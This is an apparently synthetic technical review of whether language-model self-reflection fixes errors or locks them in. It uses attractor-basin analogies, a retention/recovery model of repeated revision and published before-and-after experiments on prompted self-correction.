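# Does self-reflection in language models correct errors or deepen the attractor basins around them?

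## Self-reflection and attractors: the basic ideas

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that it computes from all the text so far. Self-reflection is any step in which the model re-examines its earlier output and may change it. A user or a program that calls the model can request it, and some models do it unprompted while reasoning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) similarly defines self-reflection as the ability to "revisit, evaluate, and revise" earlier outputs.

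The case for reflection rests on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) finds this hypothesis behind much of the literature. But the same model reviews the answer, with the same gaps in its knowledge, and the wrong answer is now part of its input. Further reasoning might correct that answer, or it might only make the model more likely to keep it.

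The term "attractor" comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of what happens when one rule is applied repeatedly. A wrong answer that survives every round of checking resembles an attractor, a resting state that nearby states move towards. The comparison is useful mainly because it separates the question of whether an answer is stable under further reflection from the question of whether it is correct.

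### Three practices under one name

The simplest form of self-reflection is prompting a model to review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in three steps in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answers a question, reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers the question again with the feedback in its context. One of their review prompts told the model to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect".

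Critique-and-revise loops repeat that process. Two systems from 2023 are the usual historical examples. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model to draft an output, criticise it and rewrite it in response. The model repeats the criticism and rewriting until the criticism contains a signal to stop, for at most four rounds. The paper tested this method on seven tasks, from dialogue to mathematics. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) works across whole attempts at a task. An actor model tries the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a lesson. The lesson goes into a memory, usually of one to three entries, which the actor reads before it starts the task again.

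Reasoning models check their own work without an external loop. Developers train them, typically by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before or between answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, tracks ten reflective words, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", whose total count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also uses phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" to identify reconsideration.

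Reflective phrases are weak evidence of improvement. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that, in a test on 500 competition mathematics questions, DeepSeek's base model already produced "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. The trained model reflected more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

### Where the information comes from

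A prompted review and a revision loop can look identical from outside but still differ in the most important respect, which is whether the model receives external feedback. External feedback is information from outside the model about whether or where an answer is wrong, such as a test result, a proof checker's verdict or a person's comment. Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for revision that uses only the question and the model's own earlier output.

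Experiments on intrinsic self-correction can easily include outside feedback by accident. In some early experiments, the program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the answer was right. Such a loop can never turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so its accuracy cannot fall. Huang and colleagues found that the gains vanished when they removed the key. Kamoi and colleagues accordingly classify Self-Refine as intrinsic and split Reflexion in two, because its question-answering runs relied on the answer key, while its game and programming runs relied on a game environment or a code interpreter.

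Some setups mix internal and external feedback. In Reflexion's programming runs, the model writes its own unit tests (small checks of what a function returns) and an interpreter runs them. A crash gives the model outside information, but a test whose expected value the model got wrong only repeats the model's mistake. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, also count a separately trained critic model as external. They distinguish correction during training from correction while the model is writing an answer or afterwards. Training changes the model's weights, whereas reflection, in the sense used here, changes only the text the model is given.

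### States, attractors and basins

A dynamical system consists of a state and an update rule. The state describes the system at one moment in enough detail for the rule to determine the next state. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a sequence of states called a trajectory. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and a cycle is a set of states that the system moves through repeatedly in the same order. If a model keeps the same answer every time it rereads it, that answer is a fixed point of revision. If the model keeps alternating between two answers, those answers form a cycle.

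An attractor is a state, or a repeating set of states, that a system moves towards from nearby starting points. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up there. Not every fixed point is an attractor. For example, a pencil balanced on its tip is at rest, but the slightest push makes it fall.

Under these definitions, a stable state can correspond to a wrong answer, in which case it is a false fixed point. Self-Refine contains an early example. Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback on its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and accuracy went from 74.8% to 75.0%. On those figures, ChatGPT approved a wrong answer on at least 19 of every 100 problems. Accuracy rose by more than five percentage points when an outside source could identify the incorrect answers.

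How stable is a given attractor? The traditional measure, local stability, looks at tiny displacements and asks how fast they shrink. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, argued that this is too local to say what happens after a large push, and proposed measuring the size of the basin instead. Choose a region Q of possible states, let B be the basin, and define

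S = Vol(B ∩ Q) / Vol(Q)

Basin stability, S, is the probability that the system returns to the attractor after a random push lands it somewhere in Q. Estimating it doesn't require mapping the basin. One runs the system from T starting points drawn at random from Q and divides M, the number of runs that reach the attractor, by T. The standard error is √(S(1 − S)/T), which stays below 0.023 for 500 runs however many dimensions the system has. In *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) generalize the definition to allow any probability distribution over pushes, not only a uniform one over Q. A basin stability value is therefore meaningless without a stated distribution, since small pushes will make almost any attractor look stable. The nearest equivalent for language models is the return rate, the share of runs that still reach the correct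 answer after an experimenter has planted an error.

Menck and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures with a simple model of the Amazon. Forest cover above a critical threshold grows back towards its full level, and below the threshold the trees die out and leave savanna. Suppose full cover is 80%. If a drier climate raises the threshold from 20% to 70%, the share of starting levels of cover that lead back to forest drops from 80% to 30%. The forest still recovers from a small loss at the same rate, so a researcher tracking only that rate would see no warning.

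### A worked example with one right and one wrong answer

Let a single number x stand for how far a model leans, with +1 for the correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. One round of reflection changes x to

x′ = x + a(x − x³ + h)

The parameter a sets how strongly each round acts, and h is a constant push towards the correct side. When h = 0, the fixed points are −1, 0 and +1, where the bracket is zero. The slope of the rule at a fixed point is the factor by which one step multiplies a small displacement. The slope is 1 − 2a at both answers and 1 + a, which exceeds 1, at the midpoint, 0. If a is between 0 and 1, small displacements from either answer therefore die away, while those from the midpoint grow. For any small a, the midpoint is also the boundary between the basins.

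With a = 0.4, a lean of 0.2 grows over seven rounds to 0.28, 0.38, 0.51, 0.66, 0.81, 0.92 and 0.98. A lean of −0.2 takes the same values with a minus sign. Confidence rises in both cases, and the final answer is the one the model leaned towards at the start.

The table gives the effect of changing each parameter. The last column assumes starting points spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5. (Far outside that range a strong step can overshoot: with a = 0.4 and h = 0, a start at 2 lands at −0.4, in the wrong basin.)

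| a | h | Slope at correct answer | Slope at wrong answer | Basin boundary | Starts that end correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.87 | −0.21 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | no attractor | none | 100% |

Raising a from 0.1 to 0.4 makes each well deeper, so a small displacement shrinks a hundredfold in three steps instead of about 21. The edges of the basins don't move, so reflection makes answers firmer without making more of them correct. If 70% of first answers fall on the correct side, 70% of final answers are correct at either setting.

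A push of h = 0.2 moves the correct attractor to about 1.09, the wrong one to about −0.88, and the boundary between them to about −0.21, so a model that leans slightly the wrong way now ends up right. Once h exceeds 0.385, the wrong attractor disappears and every starting point leads to the correct answer, but progress can be slow just above that threshold. At h = 0.4 and a = 0.1, a run passing x = −0.58 moves by only about 0.0015 a step, and an observer who stopped after ten rounds would record a stable wrong answer even though no attractor exists there.

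The everyday word "stuck" thus covers three distinct properties. Depth is how strongly a state pulls back what strays from it. Width is how many starting points lead to that state, and the forest model shows that width can change while the local pull stays constant. Tilt is a push that favours one answer over the other, and in this example reflection improves accuracy only when the tilt favours the correct answer. With h = −0.2, the tilt favours the wrong answer, and reflection turns mildly correct leanings into firm errors.

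The equation with h = 0 is standard. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) uses it to describe gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks) on a landscape with two valleys. The resting points lose their stability at a = 1, cycles of growing length follow as a increases, and near a = 1.6 the state jumps chaotically between the valleys. The equivalent in self-reflection would be a reviser that overreacts so much that it never settles on an answer.

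In the example, external feedback that keeps arriving, such as a repeated hint, acts like h. A single decisive test result acts more like a jump in x, which can move the model across a boundary it would never cross by itself. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) formally models tool use as this kind of jump. Generation pauses while the tool runs, and the state jumps when the result enters the context.

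### Why a language model fits the picture only loosely

The worked example defines x as the state. For a language model, researchers have to choose what counts as the state, and their choice affects the findings. Menck and colleagues illustrate basins with a marble on a bumpy track submerged in honey, so that the marble has no momentum and its position alone determines where it goes next. Nothing similar ensures that the state chosen for a language model is enough to determine what the model does next.

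The simplest choice of state is the latest answer. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating refinement as a single operation applied repeatedly to a text. But the latest answer is often an incomplete state. In Self-Refine's basic formula, the model receives the question, the current draft and the current criticism. The implemented system also appends every earlier draft and criticism, so two runs with identical current drafts can produce different next drafts. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) makes the more general point that the next token depends on more than the last one, because the model's internal state accumulates information from all earlier tokens.

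Treating the whole transcript as the state solves that problem, but the transcript grows with every token, so the system can never return to an earlier state and strictly speaking has no fixed points. Farid notes that claims about loops and attractors in generated text actually describe its most recent part. How a program stores the text also matters. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed a small OpenAI model its own output for 30 steps, appending each output to the record in some runs and replacing the record with it in others. When the record is replaced, any text an experimenter injects becomes the next state, so a resulting change of course is weak evidence of how stable the model's earlier position was.

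A third option is the hidden state, the vector of internal activations that a model computes at a given layer and token. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) distinguish two trajectories through these states. One tracks the newest token's hidden state across generation steps, and the other tracks a single token upward through the layers. Each layer has its own weights, so the path through the layers does not repeat a single rule, and a "fixed point" there means something weaker than in the worked example. Following the path from token to token, they found that tiny changes to the input could grow in sudden jumps while the trajectories stayed within bounds, which is hard to reconcile with any picture of smooth wells.

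The meaning of "attractor" depends on which state is being described. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, use it for regions where a model's layers bring together prompts on the same subject. For example, questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom end up close to each other at layer 24 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Such a region corresponds to a topic, so it could contain false statements about Gandalf as well as true ones. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses "attractor-like basins", explicitly as an analogy, for the characteristic endpoints that copies of one model reach when they talk to each other. Neither usage bears directly on whether revision fixes mistakes. Kaplanski notes that "a locked-in hallucination is a stable hallucination", so his measurements of stability don't show whether an answer is correct.

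A model usually samples its tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely one. In a noisy system, the state tends to stay in a basin for a while but can always leave. Hendrik Kramers showed in 1940 that the average time to escape a basin grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. For the two-valley landscape above, whose barrier is 1/4, halving the noise from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the average escape time about twelve times longer. Noise therefore makes depth matter in a way it did not before. With random noise of a fixed size at every step, raising a from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies the exponent by four, so the state stays far longer at either answer, right or wrong.

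Farid found the same law in twelve repetition loops of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, where the barrier was the gap in score between the repeated token and the highest-scoring alternative. Because these loops repeat text rather than opinions, they show only that the mathematics can carry over. Every experiment on reflection also has a baseline rate of change from noise. In Kaplanski's append runs, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters of text about 35% of the time, so a changed answer after reflection doesn't prove that reflection caused the change.

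### Four things reflection might be doing

Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to show whether self-reflection corrects errors or deepens attractor basins. A model that scores 60% both times may have changed nothing, or it may have corrected ten answers and spoiled ten others. Researchers therefore count changes in each direction. The retention rate is the share of correct answers that are still correct after a round of revision, and the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that become correct. With these counts and a few controls, researchers can distinguish four outcomes.

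Advocates of reflection hope that it corrects errors. This would mean that wrong answers become right more often than right answers become wrong, by a wider margin than fresh attempts at the same questions would produce. The revisions should also fix the actual error, such as a faulty line in a calculation, because a second guess can be right by luck.

Entrenchment is a systematic tendency for further reasoning to move a belief in the direction it already leaned, as in the run from 0.2 to 0.98 and its mirror image. When a model entrenches, its confidence rises with each round on right and wrong answers alike, and its wrong answers become harder to correct the longer it has reasoned. A stable answer is not necessarily entrenched, since it can stay the same without becoming harder to change. A plausible mechanism is that each time the model restates an answer, it adds text in that answer's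 favour to the transcript. Farid describes repetition loops this way, as a well that deepens, up to a limit, while the system occupies it. Liangming Pan, whose group measured how far six models favour their own output, told Communications of the ACM, in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, that this bias "becomes stronger and stronger" over rounds of self-correction.

Another possibility is re-generation, where the revision is just another draw from the model's usual distribution of answers and targets no error in particular. To test this, we can ask the same question many times from scratch. If revised answers are right as often as fresh ones, whatever the first answer was, the critique contributed nothing. This comparison has to be made question by question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Redrawing alone would keep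 82% of correct answers correct and fix only 18% of wrong ones, so the model would seem to stick to its first answers even though the new draws don't depend on them. The comparison should also allow both methods the same number of responses, because a review uses several. Huang and colleagues did this for debates among copies of one model. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% on grade-school mathematics and a majority vote among independent answers reached 88.2%.

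The last outcome is drift away from correct answers. Right answers turn wrong more often than wrong ones turn right, by more than redrawing the answers would produce, and accuracy falls as the rounds go on. Huang and colleagues suggest that the review prompt itself can be the cause, since it may carry no information about the problem and can still pull the model off an answer that was already the best it had. Multiple-choice questions are especially prone to this because the wrong options are usually plausible enough to attract a model that has just been told to look for problems. Drift and entrenchment both leave a model with wrong answers, but a drifting model should keep more of its first answers, while an entrenched one should change more of them.

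## Theory: when repeated revision helps and when it locks in errors

The retention rate R and the recovery rate C describe one round of revision. If they stay the same from round to round, they also determine the accuracy reached after many rounds, so they give a baseline for judging whether a model's errors are stuck.

### The two-state model

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises every answer again and again. Let Acc(t) be the share of answers that are right after t rounds. The right answers after the next round are those that were right and survived plus those that were wrong and recovered:

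Acc(t+1) = R·Acc(t) + C·(1 − Acc(t))

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derived this equation for a single round, where it is true by definition. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a theory by treating R and C as constants over many rounds.

With constant rates, accuracy stops changing at the level L where Acc(t+1) equals Acc(t). Solving for it gives

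L = C/(1 − R + C)

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to L by R − C, so

Acc(t) = L + (R − C)^t · (Acc(0) − L)

Accuracy gets most of the way to L in one round if R − C is near 0, but takes many rounds if R − C is near 1. Yang and colleagues call L an upper bound, which is a little misleading, because accuracy that starts above L falls towards it.

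They tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated R and C from one round of revision, predicted the accuracy curve, and compared it with five actual rounds in which they simply asked the question again. The predicted curves closely matched the real ones. The direct evidence that R and C stay constant is more limited because it comes from one model, Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct.

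### The break-even rule

Revision raises accuracy when it repairs more answers than it spoils, which means C·(1 − Acc) > (1 − R)·Acc. Rearranged, the condition is

C/(1 − R) > Acc/(1 − Acc)

The right-hand side is the odds that an answer is currently right. The left-hand side equals L/(1 − L), the same odds at the resting level L, so revision helps exactly when accuracy is below L. Reitich (2026) derives this rule in *Correction and Corruption* and credits Liu and Meng with reaching it independently.

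If a model starts with 80% accuracy, or odds of 4 to 1, and corrects 20% of its wrong answers in each round of revision, small differences in the share of right answers it keeps determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

| R | C/(1 − R) | R − C | Accuracy after 1 round | After 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
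| 0.90 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Retention matters this much because there are four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. The imbalance grows quickly with accuracy. Reitich points out that for revision to help, C must be more than 3 times the loss rate 1 − R at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time and spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will become less accurate even if it corrects every error. The same review procedure can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one even when both are equally good at reviewing.

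The rule also explains why telling a model to be more critical may achieve nothing. If the instruction doubles C but also doubles the share of right answers lost, the ratio is unchanged and so is L. (In their earlier paper, Yang and colleagues found that prompts usually do trade one rate against the other.)

Accuracy alone reveals very little about how often revision repairs wrong answers or spoils right ones. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Reitich calculates that the model could have repaired anywhere from none to all 9 of its wrong answers, while spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones. If the rates stayed constant over further rounds, accuracy would eventually fall to zero if the model had repaired none, but settle near 92% if it had repaired all 9.

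The middle row of the table also hides changes in individual answers. Out of 100 questions, four right answers turn wrong in every round and four wrong answers turn right. A wrong answer lasts five rounds on average, and a right answer lasts twenty. Because individual answers keep changing after accuracy reaches a fixed point, a flat accuracy curve is no evidence that a model has settled into attractors.

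### What it takes for an error to be trapped

When R and C stay constant across rounds, the first answer matters less with each revision. If every first answer is right in one run and wrong in another, the gap between their accuracies after t rounds is (R − C)^t. With R = 0.95 and C = 0.20, that gap is 24 percentage points after five rounds and 6 after ten. Wrong answers do not get trapped, because each has the same 20% chance of being corrected in every round, however long it has been wrong.

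Yang and colleagues ran this test on Llama3-8B-Instruct. They supplied the first answers themselves, varying starting accuracy from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The model's final accuracy was the same each time.

Constant rates produce something like trapping only when R is near 1 and C is near 0. At R = 0.99 and C = 0.01, the gap is still 90 points after five rounds and takes 34 rounds to halve. The starting point eventually stops mattering in this chain too, but a five-round experiment would be too short to show it.

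The other cause of trapping is that questions differ in how easily the model corrects its errors on them. Yang and colleagues begin their derivation with a single question, which has its own retention and recovery probabilities. These stay the same from round to round because the model sees only its latest answer. The averages across questions can still change, because hard errors make up more of those that remain as the easy ones are corrected.

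Suppose 20 answers out of 100 are wrong. Ten of them recover with probability 0.4 per round, the other ten never do, and right answers stay right. In the first round, four answers recover on average, so the pooled C is 4/20 = 0.20. That leaves six recoverable errors and ten permanent ones. In the second round, 2.4 recover on average, and C is 2.4/16 = 0.15. C then falls to about 0.11 in the third round and 0.07 in the fourth. Someone who measured only the first round would predict 93% accuracy after five rounds and 100% eventually, but the actual figures are 89% and 90%.

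A falling C is therefore a sign of trapped items, but errors that are merely slow to recover also make C fall. If the stubborn ten recovered with probability 0.05, C would drop from 0.225 to about 0.185 and then level off near 0.05 instead of going to zero, so it takes many rounds to tell the two cases apart.

Entrenchment would also make C fall, since each surviving error would become harder to correct. If the model sees only its latest answer, supporting text doesn't accumulate, so C has more likely fallen because the easy errors have already been corrected. If the model sees the whole transcript, an experimenter can take a wrong answer that survived five rounds and present it in a new conversation as a first attempt. If the model then corrects it much more often, that would suggest the transcript was entrenching the error.

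A steady C doesn't rule out trapped items. In the 100-question example, if 5% of right answers turn wrong each round and each new error has a 0.4 probability of recovering per round, four errors recover each round and four new ones replace them. C stays at 0.20 and accuracy at 80% indefinitely, while the same ten questions remain wrong. Identifying those ten requires tracking individual questions.

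The starting-accuracy test also misses one kind of locked-in error. It detects questions on which the model keeps whatever answer it is given, right or wrong, so that each question has two attractors. On other questions, the model may eventually abandon any right answer but never abandon a particular wrong one. That wrong answer is then the only attractor, and its basin covers every starting point. Final accuracy on these questions doesn't depend on the starting answer, so the result for Llama3-8B-Instruct doesn't show how many of them there are.

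Reitich measured how much error pooled rates can cause in predictions. One model solved arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, then solved them again after reading another model's solution. Rates averaged over all levels predicted accuracy on a new sample to within 0.8 percentage points, as long as the mix of levels stayed the same. When the evaluation counted only one level at a time, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and fitting separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. The experiment doesn't test self-reflection, because the second model's solution is outside information, but the same averaging problem applies to self-reflection.

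### A stable loop around a wrong answer

The two-state model counts right and wrong answers without describing what holds any of them in place. Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, approaches that question with a linear feedback model from control engineering. Its essential part can be written as

z(t+1) = A·z(t) + b + noise

Here z is a list of numbers describing the system's state, A is a matrix that carries the state forward, and b is a constant push. Without noise, the state rests at the point z* that satisfies z* = A·z* + b, which is

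z* = (I − A)⁻¹·b

where I is the identity matrix. Now let d be the state's deviation from z*. Substituting gives d(t+1) = A·d(t) + noise, and b has dropped out. Deviations die away if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. So A alone determines whether the resting point is stable, but its location depends on b as well. If a decision boundary divides states that produce the right answer from states that produce a wrong one, z* can lie on either side.

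Suppose the state is a single number, with positive values meaning the right answer, and each revision multiplies it by A = 0.5 and then adds b. If b = 0.3, the state settles at 0.6. If b = −0.3, it settles at −0.6, even when it starts firmly on the correct side. From 1, it moves to 0.2, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.5 in the first four steps. Small disturbances shrink by half per step in both cases, so measuring how fast they shrink can't show which system settles on the wrong answer.

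Okutomi's equations describe an estimator that tracks a hidden quantity x, which evolves as x(t+1) = A·x(t) + noise, using noisy observations y = H·x + noise. At each step, the estimator predicts the next observation and corrects its estimate by a gain K times the prediction error. The estimation error evolves according to the matrix A − KH and stays bounded if that matrix's spectral radius is below 1.

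The paper calls a loop that settles around the wrong state the linear analogue of a false fixed point. These equations don't produce one if the noise averages zero and the estimator uses the correct A and H, because the average error then goes to zero. A false fixed point requires a consistent error, which b represents in the simpler form. Suppose x is constant and every observation is too high by an amount s. The estimate ends up too high by exactly s whatever the gain, and raising the gain towards 1 only gets it there faster. A language model that treats its own answer as evidence may have a similar problem, because its check shares the answer's bias. Okutomi lists misspecified models among the things the theory omits, and offers the theory as a framing, not as a description of how transformers compute. The paper's measurements of hidden states at least fit the idea that confident errors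 can be as stable as confident correct answers.

A stable linear system has only one resting point, so it can represent an inescapable wrong answer but not two competing ones. For that, the feedback must be nonlinear. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) analyses a minimal case in which a population or a simple learner chooses between two actions, and the current choice affects how attractive each action looks. The choice rule is softmax, the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. If m is the probability of one action minus the probability of the other, a rule of this kind is

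m′ = tanh(βm/2)

where β measures how sharply choices respond to differences. Below β = 2, the system returns to indifference from any start. Above it, indifference becomes unstable and two new resting points appear. At β = 3, they are at about ±0.86, which means choosing one action 93% of the time. The initial lean decides which, as in the earlier two-valley example.

### SPARC and the opposite condition

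In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu proposed a theory called SPARC in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. It ties failure to a spectral radius of at least 1, which seems to reverse Okutomi's account. SPARC is meant to explain why models often correct an error from a user but leave the same error alone in their own output, a pattern known as the self-correction blind spot.

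SPARC follows a small disturbance of the hidden state from token to token. The Jacobian matrix J(t) gives the effect of a small change at one token on the hidden state at the next. Multiplying these matrices over T tokens gives F, which maps an early disturbance to its later effect. SPARC's central theorem is that the blind spot occurs if and only if the spectral radius of F is at least 1.

The two theories are compatible because they define deviations relative to different things. In the linear feedback model, the system is resting at a wrong answer and any movement away from it is a deviation, even movement towards the truth, so shrinking deviations preserves the error. In SPARC, the system is on a correct path and the deviation is the error, so shrinking deviations removes it. In both cases, contraction returns the run to where it would have gone undisturbed. SPARC's condition may therefore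 apply only to slips, meaning errors off the model's usual path, such as those an experimenter plants. If the usual path leads to a wrong answer, a radius below 1 shrinks corrections to that answer too.

Even for slips, SPARC's assumptions are hard to defend. It assumes that each token's hidden state equals the previous token's hidden state plus an update. In a transformer, updates are instead added from layer to layer at a single token. The next token starts from its own input embedding and receives information from earlier tokens through attention. A product of matrices built on the assumed update therefore does not describe how a transformer carries an error forward.

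The spectral radius also describes the long-run effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly, but a model generates a given stretch of text once. A single application can lengthen a vector even when the spectral radius is below 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, but it turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. Okutomi gives the same warning about feedback loops with stable eigenvalues.

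The proof then has to link the size of a disturbance to whether the model detects it. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a disturbance that persists escapes detection, while one that fades is detected and revised. But a larger effect on the output should be easier to notice, and a disturbance can fade without being detected. They also treat a user's error as a token and the model's own error as a disturbance of the hidden state, although the model reads its own earlier output as tokens too.

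A second theorem concerns correction markers such as the word "Wait". It defines a marker's sensitivity κ as the size of the change it makes to the hidden state, relative to the combined size of the state and the change. With ρ for the spectral radius of F, a marker is supposed to trigger correction if and only if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The proof derives the opposite inequality. It requires the radius to stay below 1 after the marker's disturbance, which gives the condition that κ must be less than the value in the theorem. The theorem reverses the inequality on the grounds that the marker must overcome the worst case, which doesn't follow from the calculation.

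The threshold is also uninformative where it is needed. If ρ is at least 1, the threshold is zero or negative and any marker passes, so it is vacuous, as the paper acknowledges. If ρ is below 1, there is no blind spot to remove, according to the first theorem. The paper's explanation of why "Wait" works compares a sensitivity of 0.243 with a threshold of 0.026, which assumes ρ = 0.95, so it falls in this second case.

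The reported measurements show the predicted pattern. Two models trained by imitating examples had estimated radii of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind-spot rates of 64% and 62%. Two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning had radii of 0.81 and 0.74 and rates of 10% and 7%. But with only two models of each kind, anything else that reinforcement learning changes would explain the pattern equally well. The paper also describes the size of its improvement over earlier methods as consistent with a "guideline for theoretical papers", which is an odd standard for an experimental result. SPARC leaves open the sensible question of whether an error grows or fades as the text continues. Planting errors is a more direct way to answer it.

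### Can revision add anything without new information?

One objection to intrinsic self-correction applies however answers change over repeated revision. A model produces its first answer from the question, its weights and random sampling, so the answer can't contain any information about the truth that wasn't already in the question and the weights. It is unclear, then, why rereading the answer should help.

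Information theory has a precise version of this, the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, Q the question together with everything the model knows, and A the text that the model writes. If the model has no access to Y except through Q, then

I(Y; Q, A) = I(Y; Q)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Adding the model's own text to the question reveals nothing more about the correct answer. For an ideal reasoner, one that instantly draws every conclusion its knowledge supports, that settles the matter. Its first answer is already the best it can give, and a second look can at most leave it as good.

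For real models, which have limited computation, the inequality is often no constraint. A well-posed mathematics problem fully determines its answer, so the information is there from the start. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by dividing by successive primes takes 23 divisions, but checking a proposed answer of 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A reasoner limited to a few steps may well guess wrong, notice that the product is wrong, and guess again, which will make it right more often.

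How good does the check have to be? Suppose a fresh attempt at a question is right with probability p. The check rejects a share u of wrong answers and a share v of right ones, and the model replaces each rejected answer with a fresh attempt. A wrong answer recovers if the check rejects it and the new attempt succeeds, so C = u·p. A right answer is lost if the check rejects it and the new attempt fails, so 1 − R = v·(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives the long-run odds of a right answer:

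C/(1 − R) = (u/v) · p/(1 − p)

Checking multiplies the odds that a single attempt is correct by u/v, where u is the rate at which the model rejects wrong answers and v is the rate at which it rejects right ones. It helps whenever u is greater than v, even if the model misses most of its errors. If a single attempt is correct with probability p = 0.8, and u = 0.4 and v = 0.1, the odds rise from 4 to 16 and accuracy from 80% to 94%. If u equals v, revision is no better than generating a new answer, and if v is larger, accuracy falls.

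This puts the dispute in a more useful form, because u/v can vary from question to question. It should be high where checking is easier than solving, as with factoring a number. It should be close to 1 for a question such as someone's date of birth, where the model would have to check its answer against the same faulty memory that produced it. The worst case is a misconception that affects both the answer and the check. If a model has learned a false rule of algebra, its check will pass answers that follow the rule and reject those that don't. On such questions u is near 0 but v is not, so the model will abandon a right answer even if it finds one, which is the single wrong attractor described above.

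*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) measures both rejection rates and finds that the models it tests cannot reliably recognise their own correct answers, even though checking is in principle the easier task. Over repeated rounds, the models break more answers than they fix. In terms of the formula, either v exceeds u or the revised answers are worse than fresh attempts would be.

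External feedback escapes the information argument because it comes from outside the model. In the extreme case of an answer key, R = 1, and Yang and colleagues' formula becomes

Acc(t) = 1 − (1 − C)^t · (1 − Acc(0))

which approaches 100% for any C above zero. Questions that the model never gets right would still hold it below that. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about verifiers in general. Their feedback is more reliable because it is less entangled with the original draft, but correction still depends on locating the error and choosing what to go back to. A verifier can stop a model from discarding a right answer, but the model still has to produce one.

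## Before-and-after experiments on prompted revision

The most direct test of reflection is to ask a model a question, ask it to review its answer, and score both answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) sorts the questions into four groups: right both times, wrong both times, changed from wrong to right, and changed from right to wrong.

Counting the four groups requires no extra model calls, but Reitich points out that published evaluations often give only the accuracy before and after revision.

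### Early gains and the answer key

The first results came from Kim and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that self-correction improved accuracy by about 7% on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and by around 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues reran these experiments twice, once using the answer key to decide when to stop, as in the original, and once without it. The table gives their accuracy figures in percent.

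| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Even the gains with the answer key could come entirely from the key. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and the models had up to two rounds to revise. A program that picked at random from the untried options after each wrong answer would fix half of the errors in two rounds. This would raise GPT-3.5's initial accuracy to 87.9% and GPT-4's to 91.0%. GPT-3.5 barely beat this program, and GPT-4 did worse.

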